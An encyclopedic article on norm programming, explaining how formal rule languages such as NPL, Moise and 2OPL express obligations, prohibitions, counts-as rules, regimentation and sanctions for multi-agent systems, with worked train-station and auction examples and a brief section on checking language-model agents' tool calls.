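# Norm programming: writing rules that software agents can execute

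## Software agents, norms and three ways to regulate behaviour

Norm programming is the practice of writing rules of conduct in a formal language that a computer can run, so that one program can regulate the behaviour of others. The rules, called norms, state what a program must, must not or may do under given conditions. A set of norms in such a language is a norm program, and the software that runs it is a norm interpreter. The interpreter reads events and facts, determines which norms apply, and reports or responds to violations. The practice grew out of 1990s research on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs act in a shared environment. Developers now apply similar techniques to AI systems that run on large language models.

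### Agents whose code belongs to someone else

In this field, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. In the classic description, from *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an agent works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It also exchanges messages with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative. Unlike a ticket machine, a program that plans its owner's journeys and negotiates fares with the sellers' programs would qualify.

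A company that wrote every agent in a system could regulate them by editing their code, but this is not possible in an open system. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, by Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, defines a system as open when outsiders do not know its members' internal workings, the members need not agree on what a good outcome is, and nobody can predict their interactions in advance. The standard example is an electronic marketplace, where the buyer's agent and the seller's agent come from firms with opposed interests. Neither firm is likely to share its source code, let alone accept changes to it. Some members will break rules, either because of a bug or because they benefit from it.

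Norm programming regulates behaviour that an outsider can observe. Artikis and Sergot's *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information online. The protocol's rules may let a merchant's agent quote any price, while the merchant's own designers forbid it to quote below cost. The norm programmer is concerned only with the protocol's rules. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presented a language in 2008 that also regulates only observable behaviour. The agents may run on code that the norm programmer has never read, and they need not be able to reason about norms. However, the system must be able to observe every action they take in the shared environment, a requirement that would be hard to meet in a real market.

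According to *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013), a software agent in a setting such as commerce normally represents a person or an organisation, and that person or organisation bears any punishment for what the agent does. The paper compares this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy.

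### Obligation, prohibition, permission and power

An obligation requires an action, such as buying a train ticket before going onto the platform. A prohibition forbids an action, such as boarding a train without a ticket. A permission allows an action, such as a passenger with a day ticket boarding any train that day. Logicians call these deontic notions, from a Greek word for what is binding.

Institutional power is the ability to change, through an action, facts that exist only because of an institution's rules. For example, the chair of a meeting can close it by banging a mallet on the table, but a visitor who bangs the same mallet cannot.

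Artikis and Sergot distinguish power from permission with an example from the logician David Makinson. A priest has instructions not to marry a couple of mixed faith unless they promise to raise their children in the priest's religion. The couple make no promise, but the priest marries them anyway. The priest had no permission to do so and may be reprimanded, but the marriage is valid because the priest had the power to create it. Power also differs from physical capability, since a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry people.

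*Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* points out that computer systems generally treat lacking permission to do something as lacking the power to do it. This does no harm for a locked file, but it matters in an auction. If an agent's out-of-turn bid is forbidden but valid, the price goes up and the bidder faces a penalty, whereas an invalid bid leaves the price unchanged. A language with a single notion for permission and power cannot express this difference. Artikis and colleagues say there is no general rule for deriving one from the other. Some institutions permit every exercise of a power and some forbid a few, so the programmer has to decide case by case. For consistency, Artikis and colleagues do insist that no agent should be both obliged to perform an action and prohibited from performing it at the same time.

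### Brute facts, institutional facts and counts-as rules

A brute fact is a fact about the shared environment, such as an agent standing on a platform without a ticket. An institutional fact exists only because of the rules, such as a violation having occurred. The philosopher John Searle drew this distinction and linked the two kinds of fact with counts-as rules, which derive institutional facts from other facts. An example is "Being on the train without a ticket counts as a violation". If the operator deletes this rule, a passenger can still be on the train without a ticket, but that is no longer a violation.

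Counts-as rules also explain institutional power. Raising a hand counts as making a bid, and sending a letter with certain wording counts as making an offer, if the right agent does it in the right circumstances. An agent has a power if its act satisfies such a rule. The rules can also build on one another. In the commercial example of Noriega and colleagues, handing over goods for money counts as a sale only if the seller owns the goods rather than merely possessing them, and a successful sale then changes who owns them. Ownership is itself an institutional fact, and it is both a condition of the rule and part of its result.

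This approach appeals to programmers because it cleanly separates two layers. Agents change the brute facts by acting, and the norm interpreter derives the institutional facts from them. In the programming language of Dastani and colleagues, sanctions then run in the opposite direction, from an institutional fact (a violation) to a brute one (a fine). In a norm program, "brute" means only that a fact belongs to the environment's own records and isn't derived from a counts-as rule. A fine can therefore be a brute fact in the program, even though a philosopher could fairly call both money and tickets institutional.

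### A gate or a fine

There are two broad ways to make a norm effective. Regimentation, a term that goes back to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot in 1993, makes a violation impossible by blocking the action that would cause it. Enforcement by sanction allows the violation, detects it and imposes a consequence.

Dastani and colleagues explain the choice with a simulated train station. Passengers ought to buy a ticket before they enter the platform or a train. A gate at the platform entrance would regiment the norm, since nobody without a ticket could get through. But checking every passenger at the entrance causes queues, so the station can leave the entrance open and fine people instead. Standing on the platform without a ticket is then a violation, and the system charges the passenger's credit card. Being on the train without a ticket is a more serious violation and carries a higher fine. A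 station can also combine the two methods. The short program Dastani and colleagues wrote for the example fines passengers who are on the platform without a ticket and blocks them from boarding.

A gate limits autonomy. Someone without a ticket who rushes in to help a person who has collapsed on the platform meets the same barrier as a fare dodger, unless the designer planned for that case. Haynes, Luck and colleagues (2017) argue more generally in *Engineering the emergence of norms* that designers often want agents precisely because agents can deal with problems the designers did not foresee, and that rigid control takes away some of that usefulness. Noriega and colleagues make the conceptual point that a constraint nobody can violate looks more like a law of physics than a norm.

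To fine passengers who travel without a ticket, the station has to detect them, and anyone it misses rides free. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide enforcement into monitoring the agents, deliberating about what they did, and applying sanctions, each of which needs some mechanism. Better detection also takes resources, and in the model from Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi's *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, stricter enforcement costs more. Even an agent that is caught may never pay the fine if it can leave the system and return under a new name.

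A gate also needs information, because it has to check for a ticket. But it checks at a single point, before the act, and the operator must control that point, which is often not the case. A bank can prevent an account from being overdrawn, because the balance is an entry in the bank's own software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Noriega and colleagues, who give this example, consider regimentation impossible for traditional commerce as a whole, since nothing can physically force a seller to ship the goods. Artikis and colleagues likewise treat sanctions as necessary because there are usually few opportunities for effective regimentation.

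Both methods take more forms than the station example shows. An auction house can regiment its bidding by blocking the transmission of forbidden bids. It can also redefine a valid bid so that forbidden ones have no effect, in which case bidders can still send them but no longer have the power to make them count. Sanctions need not involve money. A bidder who bids out of turn might lose the power to enter other auctions or get a bad reputation.

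Violations can also help improve the rules. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that monitors observable behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience and then selects a response. The system sanctions some disobedient agents and also logs their conduct as a sign that the rules may need reform. It sanctions trolls too, but their conduct does not influence reform. A gate would have lost most of that evidence by preventing the violations.

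### What makes a norm executable

A norm is executable when a program can decide from recorded facts whether the norm applies and whether an agent has met or broken it. "Nobody may be on the platform without a ticket" is executable because the program needs only the passenger's location and whether the passenger holds a ticket. "Passengers must be considerate" is not executable until someone writes counts-as rules for it, for example that music above a certain volume in the quiet carriage counts as inconsiderate, and the operator installs a microphone to measure the volume. "Passengers must not board with the intention of dodging the fare" is harder still, because intentions are internal to the agent and an open system gives no access to them. A norm program can at best use some observable conduct as a stand-in for the intention.

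A program can apply norms written in this form. The framework of Artikis and colleagues takes a starting state, the rules and a time-stamped list of observable events, and calculates each member's current powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions. Any party with the same inputs can repeat the calculation, which helps when two agents disagree about who is obliged to do what. A norm-aware agent, which represents norms and weighs them when deciding what to do, could also use such a calculation to check in advance which of its plans would violate a norm.

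### Three sources of norms

In norm programming a person writes the norms, whereas in norm synthesis an algorithm computes them from a model of the system or from observed behaviour. Synthesis is usually meant to help designers find a suitable set of norms before the system goes live (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, 2020). In norm emergence a shared pattern of behaviour arises from the agents' repeated interactions, without a central author, much as people on an escalator may come to stand on the same side. Researchers typically say that a norm has emerged once a chosen percentage of the agents follow it (*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, 2020).

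### Language-model agents and tool calls

Most of these ideas are older than language-model agents, which now attract the most attention. A language-model agent makes decisions using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, and acts by calling software tools. A tool call is a structured request to run a piece of software. One example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is a tool that issues refunds for lost orders. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model produces the name of a tool and a set of arguments, other code runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which may then request another tool or finish.

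Such an agent is much like a stranger's agent in an open market. The business that deploys it has usually not trained the model, and the model's refund policy is not in a line of code that anyone could edit. Written instructions influence the agent's behaviour but do not guarantee it. However, a norm interpreter fits naturally between request and execution, where it can refuse a refund above a set limit (a gate) or let it through and record a violation for someone to deal with (the first half of a fine).

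A developer can block a tool call when their own application runs the tool. When a tool runs on Anthropic's servers, as web search does, the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives any record of it, so the developer's own checks mostly come too late to prevent anything. Some conduct involves no tool at all. If the agent only writes to a customer that a refund is on its way, no money moves and no tool is called, but the message may still count as a promise if the agent had the institutional power to make one.

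## What an executable norm contains

Before software can execute a one-sentence norm, a programmer has to break the sentence into its parts. Hübner (2015), in *Normative Programming*, starts with the norm that when an auction is over, the bidder has to pay what it offered or face a fine. Following the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Hübner looks for five elements: when the norm applies; whom it addresses; whether it obliges, forbids or permits; what it aims at; and, in some norms, a sanction.

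Hübner's program for the auction norm contains two details that are missing from the sentence. It gives the bidder two days to pay, because without a deadline a program could never determine that the obligation had been broken. It also binds bidders only while they are the auction's winner, which a human reader would have assumed. The program does not include the fine, which would need another norm.

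An executable norm can have six parts. The activation condition brings the norm into force, and the addressee is the agent the norm binds. The maintenance condition must stay true for the norm to keep binding that agent. The content is what the agent must bring about, the deadline is the latest time for doing so, and the sanction is a consequence attached to the outcome.

### Alice's four seconds

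Hübner's program is in the Normative Programming Language (NPL), which Jomi Hübner designed with Rafael Bordini and Olivier Boissier. The project page, moise-lang's *NPL*, gives a general form for norms that create obligations. With one optional sanction clause, it looks like this:

```
norm <id> : <when>
  -> obligation(<who>, <while>, <what>, <deadline>)
     if unfulfilled: <sanction-rules>.
```

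The page's own example concerns an agent called Alice. The comments here name the parts:

```
norm n1
   : vl(5) & play(alice,boss)     // activation condition
  -> obligation(alice,            // addressee
                play(alice,boss), // maintenance condition
                vl(0),            // content
                `4 seconds`).     // deadline
```

The fact play(alice,boss) means that Alice has the role of boss, and vl can stand for any value in the environment, such as the level of a tank. If the level is 5 while Alice is the boss, Alice has four seconds to get it to 0. A deadline can also be a condition. For example, an agent might have to do something before a room is full.

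When the activation condition becomes true, the interpreter creates an obligation in the state "active". It then moves to one of three final states, depending on what happens first.

| Time | Alice succeeds | Alice is late | Alice loses the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Level is 5: active | Level is 5: active | Level is 5: active |
| 2 seconds | Level reaches 0: **fulfilled** | Level is 3: active | Alice stops being boss: **inactive** |
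| 4 seconds | Fulfilled | Level is still 3: **unfulfilled** | Inactive |
| 6 seconds | Fulfilled | Level reaches 0: still unfulfilled | Inactive |

In the middle column, the level drops from 5 to 3 and the activation condition is no longer true, but the obligation stays active because only the maintenance condition matters by then. An earlier version of NPL, described in *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2010), did not separate the two conditions, so an obligation became inactive as soon as the norm's activation condition stopped holding. This causes trouble when the agent's task is to change what activated the norm. One example in the paper obliges Alice to bring a value below 5 whenever it is above 5. If she succeeds, the activation condition also becomes false, and the obligation qualifies as both fulfilled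 and inactive.

The last column points to a loophole. An agent about to miss a deadline may be able to avoid a violation by giving up its role. NPL lets the programmer attach a sanction to the inactive state as well, but the programmer has to remember to add it.

### Sanctions and failures are only facts

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extended NPL with separate sanction rules. A norm can call such a rule when its obligation ends as fulfilled, unfulfilled or inactive, and several norms can share one rule. In their example, Alice has three seconds to meet an obligation, and missing the deadline calls the following rule:

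```
sanction-rule sr1(A,V) : not emergency(A) -> sanction(A,fine(V)).
```

The rule imposes a fine of V on agent A unless A is in an emergency. Suppose V is 20 and Alice is not in an emergency. The interpreter adds the fact sanction(alice,fine(20)) to its records, but no money moves. This fact triggers a second norm, which multiplies the fine by 10 (a factor set by another fact) and gives an agent called Bob two seconds to collect 200 from Alice. If Bob does not collect it in time, a further rule produces a fact requiring Bob's removal from the system. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can carry out the removal.

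This chain has to end in something outside the norm program, however many norms a programmer adds. It can end in an agent that reads the sanction and acts on it, or in an automatic mechanism such as the one that fines drivers for crossing a red light. This was also true of the 2010 version of NPL, which had no sanction rules and expressed a sanction as an obligation on someone else to punish the offender.

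For regimentation, NPL has a consequence called "fail", which marks a set of facts as unacceptable. Again the interpreter only reports the problem, and other software has to restore an acceptable state. Hübner and colleagues describe the steps when an agent requests an operation, such as committing to a task. The software saves a copy of the current state, carries out the operation and runs the interpreter on the result. If the interpreter reports a failure, the software restores the copy and tells the agent that the operation failed. Otherwise, it keeps the new state.

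This differs slightly from the station gate, which stops a passenger before anything has changed, because the software makes the forbidden change in its records and then undoes it. The procedure requires operations to run one at a time and works only for changes that software can reverse. For example, software can restore an old list of commitments but cannot bring back goods that have left a warehouse.

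### How NPL acquired prohibitions

NPL was originally designed with two primitives, obligation and regimentation, but it now has prohibitions as well. Yan and colleagues write that the language rests on the two primitives, although the grammar in their paper includes prohibitions. Moise-lang also lists prohibitions among the facts that the interpreter produces.

In the 2010 version, a norm could have only two consequences, an obligation or a failure. Everything was permitted unless a norm ruled it out, so permissions needed no construct. Hübner and colleagues illustrate prohibitions with a conference that does not accept papers of more than 16 pages. The programmer can regiment the rule, so that any attempt to submit a longer paper fails, or let the paper through and oblige the conference chair to decide what to do with it. The second method creates a duty for the chair but no violation by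 the author, even though the author broke the rule.

A prohibition needs its own life cycle, because an obligation with negated content would not work. NPL treats an obligation as fulfilled as soon as its content is true, so an obligation not to submit a long paper would be fulfilled immediately, before the author had submitted anything. In Hübner's 2015 slides, a prohibition is unfulfilled if the forbidden state comes about before the deadline, and fulfilled if the deadline passes first. Permissions in the slides are only active or inactive, since nobody can violate a permission.

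The release notes of Moise, an organisational framework that uses NPL, recommend prohibitions for properties the designer does not want to regiment, such as the maximum number of agents in a role. Current NPL therefore supports prohibition directly, and the two older methods still work.

### Norms about states and norms about actions

Alice's obligation concerns a state of the world, so the interpreter marks it as fulfilled when the tank's level reaches 0, even if another agent emptied it. A norm about actions would instead require Alice to open the valve.

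Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013), in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, sort systems that store their norms centrally by whether the norms are about states or actions. They call norms about states high-level because they specify what agents should establish but not how. OperA and MOISE+, two languages for modelling organisations, have high-level norms. InstAL, ISLANDER and OCeAN, which model institutions, have low-level norms about what participants do. Alechina and colleagues knew of no system that allowed both kinds.

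In practice, a norm about states can easily cover actions too, because a program can record an action as a fact. Moise, the successor of MOISE+, uses this to distinguish two types of goal. For an achievement goal, the obligation is that the goal is satisfied, without specifying by whom. For a performance goal, the obligation is that a particular agent has done it. Performance goals became the default in version 0.10. The "fail" procedure also makes norms about states control actions, since the software rejects any operation that would lead to a forbidden state.

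To check a norm about states, the interpreter needs only the current facts, whereas a norm about actions requires a reliable record of who did what. But with a norm about states, the interpreter can credit an agent for someone else's work or blame it for someone else's interference.

### From an organisation to a norm program

Writing every norm of an organisation by hand is laborious, because each role needs rules about who may take it, what its holders must do and what follows if they fail. MOISE+ lets a designer describe the organisation in more familiar terms, and a translator turns the description into an NPL program. The description has three parts:

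- The structural part defines roles, groups and the links between roles, such as authority or communication.
- The functional part breaks collective goals down into smaller ones and bundles these into missions that agents can commit to.
- The normative part connects the other two by specifying which roles may or must commit to which missions.

The standard example is a group of agents that write a paper together. The group has one editor and up to five writers. One mission covers managing the project, another (mCol) covers writing the content, and a third covers the references. In the normative part, row n2 obliges writers to commit to mCol within one day.

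NPL has no built-in notion of a role or a mission, so the translator has to express this row in terms of individual agents and facts. Hübner and colleagues give the result, here with comments added:

```
norm n2:
   plays(A,writer,Gr) &              // A is a writer in group Gr
   responsible(Gr,S) &               // Gr is in charge of project S
   mplayers(mCol,S,V) & V < 5 &      // fewer than five agents have committed
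   not mission_accomplished(S,mCol)  // the mission is unfinished
-> obligation(A, n2,                 // n2 is the reason for the obligation
     committed(A,mCol,S),            // content
     `now`+`1 day`).                 // deadline
```

The program uses the 2010 syntax, which has the reason for the obligation where newer programs have the maintenance condition. Most of the activation condition comes from other parts of the description. For example, the limit of five comes from the functional part, which sets how many agents can commit to each mission.

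Suppose an agent called Carol becomes a writer. The software records this, norm n2 applies, and Carol has a day to commit to mCol. Once she commits, she has fulfilled that obligation, and a general norm applies. It obliges every committed agent to achieve each goal in its mission once the agents have achieved the preceding goals and every mission either has enough agents or is already complete. In the version of this example in *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013), Carol then has seven days from the completion of the first draft (the title, abstract and section headings) to write the sections.

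The translator also generates norms that enforce the structure. If five agents have already committed to mCol, a sixth attempt leads to "fail", and the software restores the earlier state. The same happens if Carol tries to take on the management mission, which only the editor may do. An agent also fails if it tries to leave a mission before completing it, which closes the loophole from Alice's example, at least for missions. Regimentation is the default for the limit on how many agents can commit to a mission, but the designer can replace it by adding a row to the normative part. The sixth commitment then succeeds, and the editor has an hour to commit to a mission for sanctioning.

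Because norms refer to one another by label, a small error can change who gets punished. In a table in Hübner's 2013 document, norm n4 obliges the editor to take up sanctioning when n2 is unfulfilled. The table uses n2 for the duty to write content, but the generated program labels that duty n3 and uses n2 for the duty to collect references. If a sanction in the program relied on the table's labels, it would respond to a failure to collect references instead of a failure to write content.

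The main benefit of translation is that developers can change how an organisation works without rewriting the software that manages it. For instance, if agents should start on their goals before every mission has enough members, the translator only has to omit one condition from the general norm. However, the generated code is long. The paper-writing example has only two main roles and eight rows of norms, but its program takes up more than five pages. The agents never see this program, and they reason about the organisation in the terms of the original description.

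*Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) lists two pieces of software for running such organisations: S-MOISE+, which takes the traditional approach, and ORA4MAS, which uses artifacts, shared objects whose operations agents can call. Each artifact that manages a project contains an NPL interpreter, and Hübner estimated in 2015 that norm programs make up about 80% of ORA4MAS's code. ORA4MAS is part of JaCaMo, a platform that combines Moise with the agent language Jason and the environment framework CArtAgO. Designers who find the high-level language too restrictive can now write NPL norms directly in the normative part of a Moise description.

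Alechina and colleagues criticise MOISE+ as the only architecture in their comparison not based on a logical or mathematical formalism, which rules out formal analysis of an organisation's properties. The translation into NPL partly answers this criticism. NPL has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do, so any part of an organisation that the translator converts into NPL has one too. But Hübner acknowledges that the translator does not convert every part, so the resulting semantics is incomplete.

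### A "machine language" for norms

NPL has a fixed definition of what an obligation is and how it ends. García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues propose a more basic language in *Norm-Oriented Programming Language for Electronic Institutions*. They describe it as a "machine language" for norms, on which others could build higher-level languages. In this language, obligations, permissions and prohibitions are just entries in a database, and the programmer writes the rules that give them their effects.

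Each rule has a condition on the left and a list of updates on the right. After the agents have acted, the interpreter applies the rules to the current facts, adding some and deleting others to produce the next state of the system. The facts can include constraints, such as a minimum price or a latest time, which the interpreter checks with a constraint solver.

The developers apply the language to electronic institutions, in which agents interact by sending messages within set scenes, such as an auction followed by a payment. Agents can attempt to send any message, but the institution does not have to accept it. The following rule, from the later García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, deals with prohibited messages. It appears here in abbreviated form, with I standing for a message from agent A:

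```
att(S,W,I) & prh(S,W,I) &         // A attempts a prohibited message
oav(A,credit,C) & C2 = C * 0.9    // A's credit, less 10%
  ~>
del(att(S,W,I)),                  // discard the attempt
del(oav(A,credit,C)),             // remove the old credit
add(oav(A,credit,C2))             // record the new credit
```

In one of the paper's sample states, a buyer with a credit of 3,000 has agreed to buy a car for 1,200 and may not ask to leave the payment scene. If the buyer asks anyway, the interpreter would discard the request and impose a fine of 300, reducing the credit to 2,700. Unlike an NPL sanction rule, this rule can change the credit balance itself because the balance is one of the facts the interpreter manages. A different rule could accept the message and still charge the fine.

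Constraints let a single obligation cover every acceptable payment. In the buyer's obligation to pay, the price is a variable that must be at least 1,200, and the time is a variable that must be earlier than 20. Similarly, in the developers' version of a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone bids, the auctioneer is obliged to restart at more than 120% of the bid price if two bids are simultaneous.

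In the earlier version of the language, rules could add constraints but not remove them, so a programmer could tighten a deadline but not extend it. In the later version, rules can also remove constraints. García-Camino and colleagues give a rule that extends the deadlines of obligations by deleting the old constraint and adding a new one.

This flexibility leaves more work to the programmer. A rule has to delete the event that triggered it, or it will keep firing. The order of conditions within a rule matters, and the developers advise considering the rules' combined effect, since one rule can undo or trigger another. Hübner and colleagues drew on this work for their translator but chose NPL as the target, which already defines obligations and failures.

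The interpreter also works only forwards, calculating the obligations and penalties that result from a starting state and a series of events. It cannot work out which events would lead to a desired state, or reconstruct missing facts about the past from the outcome.

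## How a norm interpreter detects and answers violations

When a passenger steps onto the platform, a norm interpreter has to update its records, determine whether the new situation breaks a norm, and respond to any violation, for example with a fine. In the "machine language" for norms, the programmer writes rules for each of these steps. Dastani and colleagues instead built the steps into their 2008 language, so the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the interpreter always processes them in the same order.

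### The station program

A program in this language has five parts. Here is the one for the train station, with comments added. A minus sign means "not":

```
Agents:          passenger PassProg 1      // name, code file, number of copies
Facts:           {-at_platform, -in_train, -ticket}    // brute facts at the start
Effects:         {-at_platform} enter {at_platform}    // precondition, action, postcondition
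                 {-ticket} buy_ticket {ticket}         // provides a ticket
                 {at_platform, -in_train} embark {-at_platform, in_train}  // boards the train
Counts-as rules: {at_platform, -ticket} => {viol1}     // violation that leads to a fine
                 {in_train, -ticket} => {viol⊥}        // violation that blocks the action
Sanction rules:  {viol1} => {fined10}                  // fine of 10 euros
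```

Under the first effect, anyone who is not on the platform can enter it, with or without a ticket, and is then on it. Dastani and colleagues reserve the name viol⊥ for regimentation, which prevents any action that would produce viol⊥.

The program works for only one passenger because its facts do not specify who is on the platform. In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues replaced these facts with ones that identify the agent, such as at_platform(X), and raised the fine to 25 euros.

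### From an action to a new state

The state of the system is a triple ⟨A, σb, σn⟩, where A is the set of agents, σb is the set of brute facts, and σn is the set of normative facts, the paper's term for institutional facts such as violations.

The interpreter needs two operations. The update function up calculates what an action does to the brute facts. If agent i performs action α, with precondition Φ and postcondition Φ′, then:

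```
up(α(i), σb) = (σb ∪ Φ′) \ ({p | -p ∈ Φ′} ∪ {-p | p ∈ Φ′})
```

The function adds the postcondition to the existing facts and then deletes the opposite of each fact it added. When the passenger enters, the function adds at_platform and deletes -at_platform. All other facts stay the same.

The other operation is closure, written Cl^R(X), which takes a set of facts X and adds everything that follows from it under a set of rules R. The interpreter adds the conclusions of all rules whose conditions hold, and repeats this until there are no new facts to add. It has to repeat the step because one violation can be a condition of another. In an example from Aştefănoaei and colleagues, speeding is a violation, and speeding and then failing to pay the fine on time is a further violation.

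The transition rule combines the two operations. Rc stands for the counts-as rules and Rs for the sanction rules:

```
Ai ∈ A and Ai –α(i)→ A′i     agent i can perform action α
σb ⊨ Φ                       the action's precondition holds
σ′b = up(α(i), σb)           new brute facts
σ′n = Cl^Rc(σ′b) \ σ′b       new violations
σ′n ⊭ viol⊥                  none of them is the reserved one
S = Cl^Rs(σ′n) \ σ′n         sanctions
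σ′b ∪ S ⊭ ⊥                  the result contains no contradiction
-----------------------------------------------------------
⟨A, σb, σn⟩  →  ⟨A′, σ′b ∪ S, σ′n⟩
```

The symbol ⊨ means that the facts on its left make the statement on its right true, and ⊭ means that they do not. The backslash removes the set on its right from the set on its left. The action happens only if every condition above the line holds, and the system then moves to the new state, in which A′ contains agent i's updated internal state.

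The interpreter derives violations afresh from the brute facts after every action, so the old violations, σn, do not affect the new ones. Fines carry over because they become brute facts.

### A passenger without a ticket

Suppose the passenger goes straight to the platform, tries to board, buys a ticket and tries again.

| Attempt | Brute facts it would produce | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
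| enter | on platform, no ticket | viol1 | The passenger enters, and the interpreter adds fined10 |
| embark | in train, no ticket, fined10 | viol⊥ | The passenger stays on the platform |
| buy_ticket | on platform, ticket, fined10 | none | The violation disappears, but the fine remains |
| embark | in train, ticket, fined10 | none | The passenger boards |

When the passenger first tries to board, the interpreter calculates the state that would result, finds the reserved violation in it and does not carry out the action. Buying a ticket makes the condition for viol1 false, so viol1 is absent from the next calculation. The fine remains, because no effect in the program deletes fined10 and the passenger has no action for paying it.

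The interpreter stores facts as a set, which cannot contain the same fact twice. Suppose the programmer adds an action for leaving the platform. A passenger who has already been fined once can then repeatedly leave and return without a ticket. Each visit produces viol1, but the interpreter adds fined10 to a set that already contains it, so the passenger pays only the first 10 euros.

A better remedy than a simple counter is to include the time of entry in the fine. Applying the sanction rules repeatedly during one visit would then produce the same fact, while a later visit would produce a new one. A counter would not work because the interpreter applies these rules after every action by any agent. If each application added 10 euros, a passenger standing on the platform would pay again whenever somebody else bought a ticket.

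### What the interpreter takes for granted

The transition rule starts from an action that the interpreter can detect. If the passenger climbs over a fence, there is no "enter" action, and the records still show an empty platform. Dastani and colleagues also assume that the norm program determines each action's effect on the environment, and they say that this form of their approach suits only closed systems.

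The records are accurate only if the programmer has written the effects correctly. In the station program, the only precondition for entering the platform is not already being on it. A passenger on the train meets this condition, so they can "enter" the platform and be recorded as both on the platform and in the train.

Sanctions follow violations automatically, as part of the same transition. Dastani and colleagues compare this to automatic traffic enforcement and note that human institutions usually rely on people such as police officers. The language has no officer who might be busy or lenient, so any exception has to appear in the rules.

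Contradictory rules block actions. Suppose one counts-as rule classifies anyone with a staff pass as authorised, and another classifies anyone on the platform without a ticket as not authorised. A staff member who tries to enter with a pass but no ticket would be both. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including viol⊥, so the staff member cannot enter. To avoid this, Dastani and colleagues require that counts-as rules with contradictory conclusions can never apply in the same situation.

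That restriction does not cover sanctions that contradict brute facts. To eject fare dodgers instead of fining them, the programmer might write a sanction rule from viol1 to -at_platform. But the transition rule adds sanctions to the brute facts without deleting their opposites, so the passenger would be both on and off the platform. The last condition above the line would then fail, and the sanction would prevent the passenger from entering at all instead of punishing the violation.

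### Deadlines in 2OPL

The 2008 language cannot express a deadline such as "buy a ticket within five minutes". It derives violations only from the current facts, and only when an agent acts, so a deadline could pass without the interpreter checking for a violation. According to Alechina and colleagues, its successors, known as 2OPL (Organisation Oriented Programming Language), add obligations, permissions, prohibitions, deadlines, conditional norms and norm change, which lets a program alter the norms.

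Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a later version of the syntax. In it, a more lenient station could have this norm:

```
norm(ticket_rule, (at_platform(X)),
     obligation(X, [ticket(X)], five_minutes, [fined(X,10)]))
```

The obligation follows the label and the precondition, and specifies an addressee, content, deadline and sanction. When a passenger called Ann enters the platform, the interpreter creates an obligation for her and must store it until she has a ticket or the deadline passes. The 2008 interpreter could not do this because it discarded all normative facts after each action.

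The interpreter runs in a loop. It observes the agents' actions, applies their effects and creates an obligation or prohibition for every norm whose precondition holds. It then checks the norms already in force, and applies the sanction if an obligation's required state hasn't been reached by the deadline or if a prohibited state has occurred. Dybalova and colleagues used the language for the rules of GeoSense, a game that combines physical and virtual play. One rule prohibits a truck from entering a certain area, with a penalty of 500 points.

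Working software came later than the theory. In 2012, Bas Testerink reported in a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Norms for Distributed Organizations*, that the existing 2OPL interpreter did not work properly. Testerink wrote a new one in Java and Prolog and added support for norms with deadlines, which had previously run only in a prototype.

### When to check

An interpreter does not have to apply its rules after every action. Aştefănoaei and colleagues compare four schedules, which they write as patterns of actions (α), counts-as rules (γ) and sanction rules (ς). An asterisk means the part before it can repeat. The names in this table are descriptive labels. The last column applies each schedule to a passenger who enters without a ticket and then buys one.

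| Schedule | Pattern | What happens to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | (αγς)* | The fine comes on entry |
| Exhaustive | (α(γς)*)* | The fine comes on entry, and so does the penalty for any violation the fine causes |
| Delayed sanctions | ((αγ)*ς)* | The interpreter records the violation on entry and imposes the fine later |
| Delayed checks | (α\*γ\*ς\*)* | There is no fine if the passenger buys the ticket before the next check |

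The 2008 language uses the immediate schedule, which can miss violations caused by the sanctions themselves. Aştefănoaei and colleagues describe a driver who runs a red light and pays the fine by automatic withdrawal. This overdraws the driver's account, which breaks the bank's rules and should lead to a further fee. But the interpreter has already applied the counts-as rules for this step and does not apply them again, so it misses the second violation.

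By Aştefănoaei and colleagues' own transition rule, the bank's sanction can still apply under this schedule, though they conclude that it never can. The overdraft is a brute fact and carries over, so the next action by any agent triggers a check that detects it. The driver avoids the sanction only if nobody acts again or if the next action pays off the debt.

A short 2OPL program by Testerink shows that discovering the problem late can be worse than missing it. In the driver example, suppose the bank regiments its rule, so that an overdrawn account produces viol⊥. The fine overdraws the account after the interpreter has checked for viol⊥, so the action goes through. From then on, the interpreter blocks every action by any agent, because the account would still be overdrawn afterward. Only an action that cleared the debt could end the standstill, and Testerink's program contains no such action.

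The exhaustive schedule alternates between counts-as and sanction rules until nothing changes, so it detects the driver's overdraft. But as Aştefănoaei and colleagues define it, it tests for forbidden states only once, before any sanctions, so it would not prevent the standstill. It may also run forever if every penalty creates a new fact that leads to another violation. Aştefănoaei and colleagues avoid this by restricting the rules. For instance, when a sanction produces the kind of fact that a counts-as rule tests for, the new fact must be shorter than the one in the rule, so the chain of penalties eventually ends.

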